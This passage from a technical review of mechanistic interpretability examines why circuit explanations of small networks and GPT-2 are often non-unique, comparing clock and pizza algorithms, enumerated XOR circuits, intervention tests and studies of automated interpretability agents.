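| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | The memorised solution disappears |

The measures show gradual progress that the loss on new examples does not. But researchers can compute them only after identifying the key frequencies in the fully trained network. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures of this kind usually work retroactively. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when that loss would suddenly drop, and they describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task.

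### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks do modular addition differently. They called Nanda and colleagues' mechanism the clock. In the alternative, the pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For one frequency, the logits are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

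On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, both 10 + 3 and 1 + 0 equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases, while the pizza algorithm gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 1 + 0. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to its centre, which doesn't indicate any answer. Using several frequencies can help, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

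Zhong and colleagues turned the differences into two measures:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

gradient symmetricity = average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs

In a pure pizza network with one frequency, the correct logit depends only on a − b, so distance irrelevance is 0. Gradient symmetricity is high for the pizza, which averages the two inputs and so treats them alike, and lower for the clock, which multiplies them.

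| Network, p = 59 | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity | Zhong and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.17 | 0.99 | Pizza |
| Ordinary attention | 0.85 | 0.33 | Clock |

General measures of fit separate the two accounts less clearly. For single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. Restricted loss would also be a poor test, because the extra factor in the pizza formula averages about 0.64 over all pairs, so keeping only the waves in a + b would leave the clock's logits at about 64% of their strength.

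*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one algorithm rather than as separate algorithms. The shared algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency picks out a group of roughly equivalent answers, and the correct answer is the one the groups share. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

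Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network hardly differ even in implementation. They examined trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues and hundreds of new ones, grouping first-layer neurons by frequency and analysing the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

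The scores of 0.17 and 0.85 are still valid, because the two networks' logits do depend on a − b to different degrees, but that difference may not mean that the networks use two algorithms. The evidence for a shared disc is strong for these designs, though it concerns an early stage of the computation. A network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. The accepted explanation of this very small network has changed substantially since 2023, so anyone using "clock" or "pizza" as the correct answer in a benchmark would need to reconsider that answer.

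### Why these measures do not transfer

Distance irrelevance can fail even on modular subtraction. Suppose a network computes a − b by reversing the sign of b and then applying the pizza algorithm. Its correct logit is |cos(w(a + b)/2)|. Among pairs with the same a − b, the sum a + b takes every possible value when p is odd, so the standard deviation within each group equals the standard deviation over all pairs. Distance irrelevance is therefore 1, and the unchanged formula misclassifies a perfect pizza as a clock. Grouping the pairs by a + b would fix this, but knowing to do so requires a hypothesis about how the network subtracts.

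Restricted and excluded loss are similarly limited because they depend on which frequencies a network uses. Another network for the same task may use different ones, as Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network did with 3, 17 and 44. Indirect-object identification may involve no relevant frequencies. Researchers can still look for a quantity that would differ between two proposed mechanisms, but they need to propose new mechanisms for each task.

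### Published explanations as answer keys

For language models, researchers often use published human analyses as the correct answer, but these can be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP changed the answer to 99.9% of indirect-object prompts. Wang and colleagues had not studied that MLP, so scoring methods against their circuit penalizes any method that finds it. Some attention heads outside the published circuit also had larger effects than some heads inside it.

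In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined the use of such explanations as an answer key for automated researchers. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and tools for running experiments on them. The agent designed its own experiments and described what each component does, and GPT-5 matched these descriptions to the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with human researchers, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run follow-up experiments.

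Some of the disagreements may have come from errors in the reference labels. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 samples of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label could still suit the narrower task for which the researchers proposed it, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support it there either.

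Agreement with the key was also ambiguous. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it data, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. To test whether Claude was relying on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell substantially. The fall shows that Claude was using the evidence, but the earlier stability could mean that it was also using memory or that enough of the real pattern survived the noise.

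Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published explanation. They exchange the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small. The score then checks whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in other groups:

silhouette score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance from the rest of its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. The table shows averages over heads.

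| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, so imperfect human explanations still contain real information. But their score for coloured objects is close to 0, which means the average head was about as close to another group as to its own. The test also treats two heads with little effect on the output as interchangeable, whatever they compute, and swapping the groups' descriptions would not change the score.

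## Why many explanations of a small network score perfectly

A published circuit can be a poor reference answer because nobody has checked all the alternatives to it. Méloux and colleagues could do this for the networks they studied, which were tiny.

### Listing every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logic gates such as XOR and searched for explanations in two directions. One search, "where-then-what", starts from the network:

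1. List every subset of the units and connections. Keep only that subset and measure its circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the whole network.
2. For each circuit with no errors, try to read every unit as a logic gate. This means choosing a cut-off that turns the unit's activations into 0s and 1s, then checking that the gate fits them on every input.

The other search, "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm:

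1. List the sequences of logic gates that compute the task.
2. For each sequence, try every way of assigning its gates to parts of the network, and test each assignment with interchange interventions. An IIA of 100% counts as perfect.

In the hand-written XOR network, the unit h1 can be read as either of two gates. It takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so a cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only the OR reading works here, because h2 is already an AND gate and two AND gates cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1). In a network with more units, many combinations of cut-offs score perfectly.

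One trained XOR network had 85 circuits with no errors. These had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 circuit-interpretation pairs. The search that started from algorithms found 159 perfect mappings that were also minimal, meaning they included no unnecessary units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for one kind of explanation that Méloux and colleagues counted, and from 8 to 3,700 for another. The number fell as they trained one network on more gates at once, up to four, perhaps because a network with more to compute has fewer spare units. Neither longer training nor noise in the training data made the explanation unique.

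They also trained a network to classify handwritten digits and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers, so the problem is not confined to logic gates. But the search left the earlier layers intact, and those layers do most of the processing that turns an image into a few useful numbers. From this result, we cannot tell how many perfect circuits the whole classifier has or how the number of explanations would grow in a language model.

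### Four inputs are a weak test

Many explanations score perfectly partly because there are so few cases to test. Two binary inputs give only four test cases, so accuracy can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. There are only 2⁴ = 16 possible functions from those inputs to a yes-or-no answer, so a function picked at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being the right one.

A network with two hidden layers of three units has 18 connections, which form 262,144 subsets. If each subset computed one of the 16 functions at random, about 16,000 would match the network perfectly. The functions are not actually random, since many subsets cut every path from input to output and always give the same answer. Still, with so many candidates and so few test cases, a perfect score is weak evidence for any one subset.

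Testing more inputs would eliminate these accidental matches, but not those caused by real redundancy. In the XOR network with two copies of h2, a circuit that keeps one copy and a circuit that keeps the other give the same output on every possible input.

### Looking more closely at the outputs

The 2026 post series "Which Circuit is it?" (whose fourth entry is *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*) tried to choose between the perfect circuits of small XOR networks. It first grouped circuits by which units they keep, and represented each group by the version with the most connections. It then replaced the yes-or-no comparison with finer ones: comparing logits, adding noise to the inputs, and multiplying the inputs to move them far from the training data. For example, (0, 1) became (0, 10), for which the right answer is still 1. The series calls agreement on outputs alone "observational faithfulness".

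A network that averages the two hand-written XOR mechanisms shows what such tests can do:

counting half = ½(h1 − 2·h2)
difference half = ½(ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1))
output = counting half + difference half

As before, an output of at least 0.5 means 1. The table gives each output, with the resulting answer in brackets.

| Input | Whole network | Counting half alone | Difference half alone |
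|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (1) |
| (0, 10) | 1 (1) | −4 (0) | 5 (1) |
| (2, 1) | 0 (0) | −0.5 (0) | 0.5 (1) |

Both halves get all four ordinary inputs right. On a direct comparison of outputs, the halves still tie, though neither matches the network exactly. On inputs far from the training data, which half does better depends on the input. The difference half agrees with the network on (0, 10), and the counting half agrees with it on (2, 1).

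The series had a similar problem when it compared a network trained on noisy inputs (standard deviation 0.2) with one trained on almost exact inputs (standard deviation 0.001).

Circuits 34 and 44 were the two leading circuits in the network trained with noise. Every circuit's answers began to differ from the network's when the test inputs were noisy. Circuit 44 appeared to follow the network's logits more closely near (0, 0), but circuit 34 gave the same answer as the network more often. Multiplying the inputs did not distinguish the two circuits.

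In the network trained without noise, the tests did separate the leading circuits, but they gave different rankings. Circuit 44 withstood noise better than circuit 47 but did worse far from the training data. Under noise, some circuits gave more correct answers than the whole network, which counts against them as descriptions of it.

This is probably because four exact training points barely constrain the network's behaviour elsewhere. Training with noise exposes the network to more of the boundary between the two answers, so the network and its circuits follow the XOR rule over a wider region. The series presents this as a suggestion because it comes from a toy setting.

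Even testing every possible input cannot always show which explanation is right. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that have identical input–output behaviour at a chosen delay, so input–output tests at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

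### Whether interventions break the tie

The next step in the series was to set individual units, inside and outside the circuit, to ordinary and extreme values and check whether the circuit predicted the effect on the whole network.

| Units changed | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Circuit 34 tracks the network slightly better than 44 | Most circuits pass |
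| Outside the circuit | Both circuits pass | Every circuit fails |

Only one of the four tests favoured circuit 34, and its lead was too small to be convincing. Extreme values inside the circuit did not distinguish the circuits, probably because these units use tanh, which levels off, so all the circuits end up in the same flat region. The failures outside the circuit are more troubling, because a unit that an explanation leaves out should not change the answer. However, extreme values may never occur in normal operation.

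*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then treated the whole circuit as one component and everything else as its environment. It ran the network on a clean input and a corrupted one and swapped activations between the two runs.

| Score | Swap | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into the corrupted run | The clean answer returns |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into the clean run | The clean answer disappears |
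| Completeness | Clean environment into the corrupted run | The clean answer does not return |
| Independence | Corrupted environment into the clean run | The clean answer remains |

Several circuits had perfect sufficiency and necessity scores. Circuit 34 alone scored highest on completeness and independence, so these two tests broke the tie between groups of units.

The four tests may overlap. Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, and necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment. Presumably the scores within each pair differ because the units that are not swapped recalculate their activations from the ones that are. If so, the deciding tests depend on how the circuit and its environment interact, which is useful to know, but they do not provide two more independent pieces of evidence. All four scores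 also come from the same four inputs.

A second tie remained among the leading versions of Circuit 34, which keep the same units but different connections. Some of these versions are not smaller or larger forms of one another. Swapping unit activations may not distinguish explanations that differ only in their connections, and the series proposes studying the weights next.

Interventions are better at distinguishing between competing explanations when the explanations predict different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network's output, and so does keeping only B. But when the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, while the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only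 A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units matches the results of both interventions.

### Whether the simplest explanation wins

Choosing the smallest circuit does not help in that example, because A and B are equally small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference that treats the two units alike can favor one circuit over the other. A preference for small circuits also rules out the circuit that correctly predicts the interventions. Size does not distinguish the two halves of the averaged XOR network either, since each has two hidden units.

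Researchers can instead encourage sparsity during training, hoping that the network itself will have fewer redundant parts. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) tested this in small networks trained on logic tasks. Sparsity methods, such as penalizing the absolute size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks left networks with one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, which is consistent with Méloux and colleagues' finding that extra tasks reduce the number of competing explanations.

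Sparsity has also failed to single out one circuit in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for an indirect-object circuit, then for a second one with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96. Random sets of those sizes would share about 46. They also found a circuit with just three connections. When they excluded any one of the three from the search, they still found a circuit that performed well.

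Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the criteria are too permissive. They search for connections that can do the task when every other connection carries zero, which is far from how GPT-2 normally runs. The accuracy score also depends only on which of two names is more probable. A three-connection circuit could therefore pass by using a route that contributes little in the intact model.

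He and colleagues used a stricter test and did find unique answers. They studied five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed, and looked for sets of attention heads that carry the answer to an indirect-object prompt. A set passed if swapping its activations changed the answer as predicted in more than 90% of cases. In each of the five models, no single head passed and exactly one pair did. In GPT-2 small itself, at least three heads were necessary.

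Combining a causal test with a preference for small sets can therefore leave only one candidate, but the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, some of the five models needed three heads. Equally accurate networks also differed in how many components they needed. Of 30 recurrent networks that tracked with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

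### Different circuits in language models

A language model has too many circuits to enumerate, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer, here Simba. This often changed the model's answer from the final one, Scar, to the intermediate one. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

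Often, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Among the questions on which the full group worked, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model was less confident. It happened for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, and for 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.

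Different subsets can belong to the same mechanism. Suppose that six neurons each reduce the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three of them can reverse it, so two groups with no neurons in common can each change the answer. If the lead is 4.5, it takes five of the six, and any two groups of five must overlap. The mechanism is the same in both cases. Yavuz's data roughly fit this additive model, since a scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects typically explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. As with the four XOR inputs, scoring only whether the answer changes hides differences in the size of the effect.

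Two larger comparisons of circuits seem to conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied how common the tokens in a copying task were, and found different circuits for rare and common tokens in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, and the same tests detected the difference.

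Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much deeper disagreement about the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Mahale ran circuit searches with thousands of combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of these produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Agreement in function, corrected for chance, was only 0.015, where 1 would be perfect. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones.

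The difference comes mostly from what the researchers varied. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method and ablation fixed while changing the inputs. Mahale also changed the ablation, the score and the search objective. As the compiled "x" network showed, a circuit under zero ablation and a circuit under resampling can both be correct answers to different questions, so some of the disagreements Mahale found are not contradictions. But that does not explain all of them. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced the share of pairs that led to different descriptions only from 73% to 59%. Even for circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits.

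### Whether there has to be one answer

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a valid explanation must be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people to control it, so several explanations can be acceptable at once. If understanding a network means knowing its one true mechanism, researchers need stricter criteria than the current ones. Méloux and colleagues also mention a middle course, judging an explanation by several kinds of evidence together.

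On any view, it is sometimes harmless for a network to have several explanations. Sun and Toneva point out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so it cannot be unique. For example, "it computes XOR" and "it subtracts twice the 'both' signal from the count" are both true of the first hand-written network. The difficult cases are explanations at the same level of detail that disagree about what the network does.

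Two explanations are interchangeable only for uses in which they make the same predictions, so researchers who take the pragmatic view have to specify the uses before they can call the choice between them unimportant. For example, someone who believes that the counting half produces the averaged XOR network's answers would expect removing that half to disable XOR, but the difference half would still give all four right answers. If control includes removing parts, the explanation fails by the pragmatic standard too.

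Agreement between analysts matters in its own right for audits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. Mahale proposes accepting a circuit-based description for this documentation only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses support it. The most common description of GPT-2's circuit had 41% support.

Combined tests help most when each can detect a different mistake. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered when Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from another capital question changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The first three results suggested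 that the neurons mattered, but only the last one tested whether they carried information about a particular city.

Researchers can also make claims that do not require a unique explanation. He and colleagues tested statements such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer", which can be true even if several sets do. They proved that repeated interventions can establish a claim while keeping the risk of error below a chosen limit only if the network is measurably different from every network for which the claim is false. In seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of 223 claims about circuits and a mechanism for refusing requests. When the available tests cannot separate two pathways, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting that either is sufficient instead of picking one.
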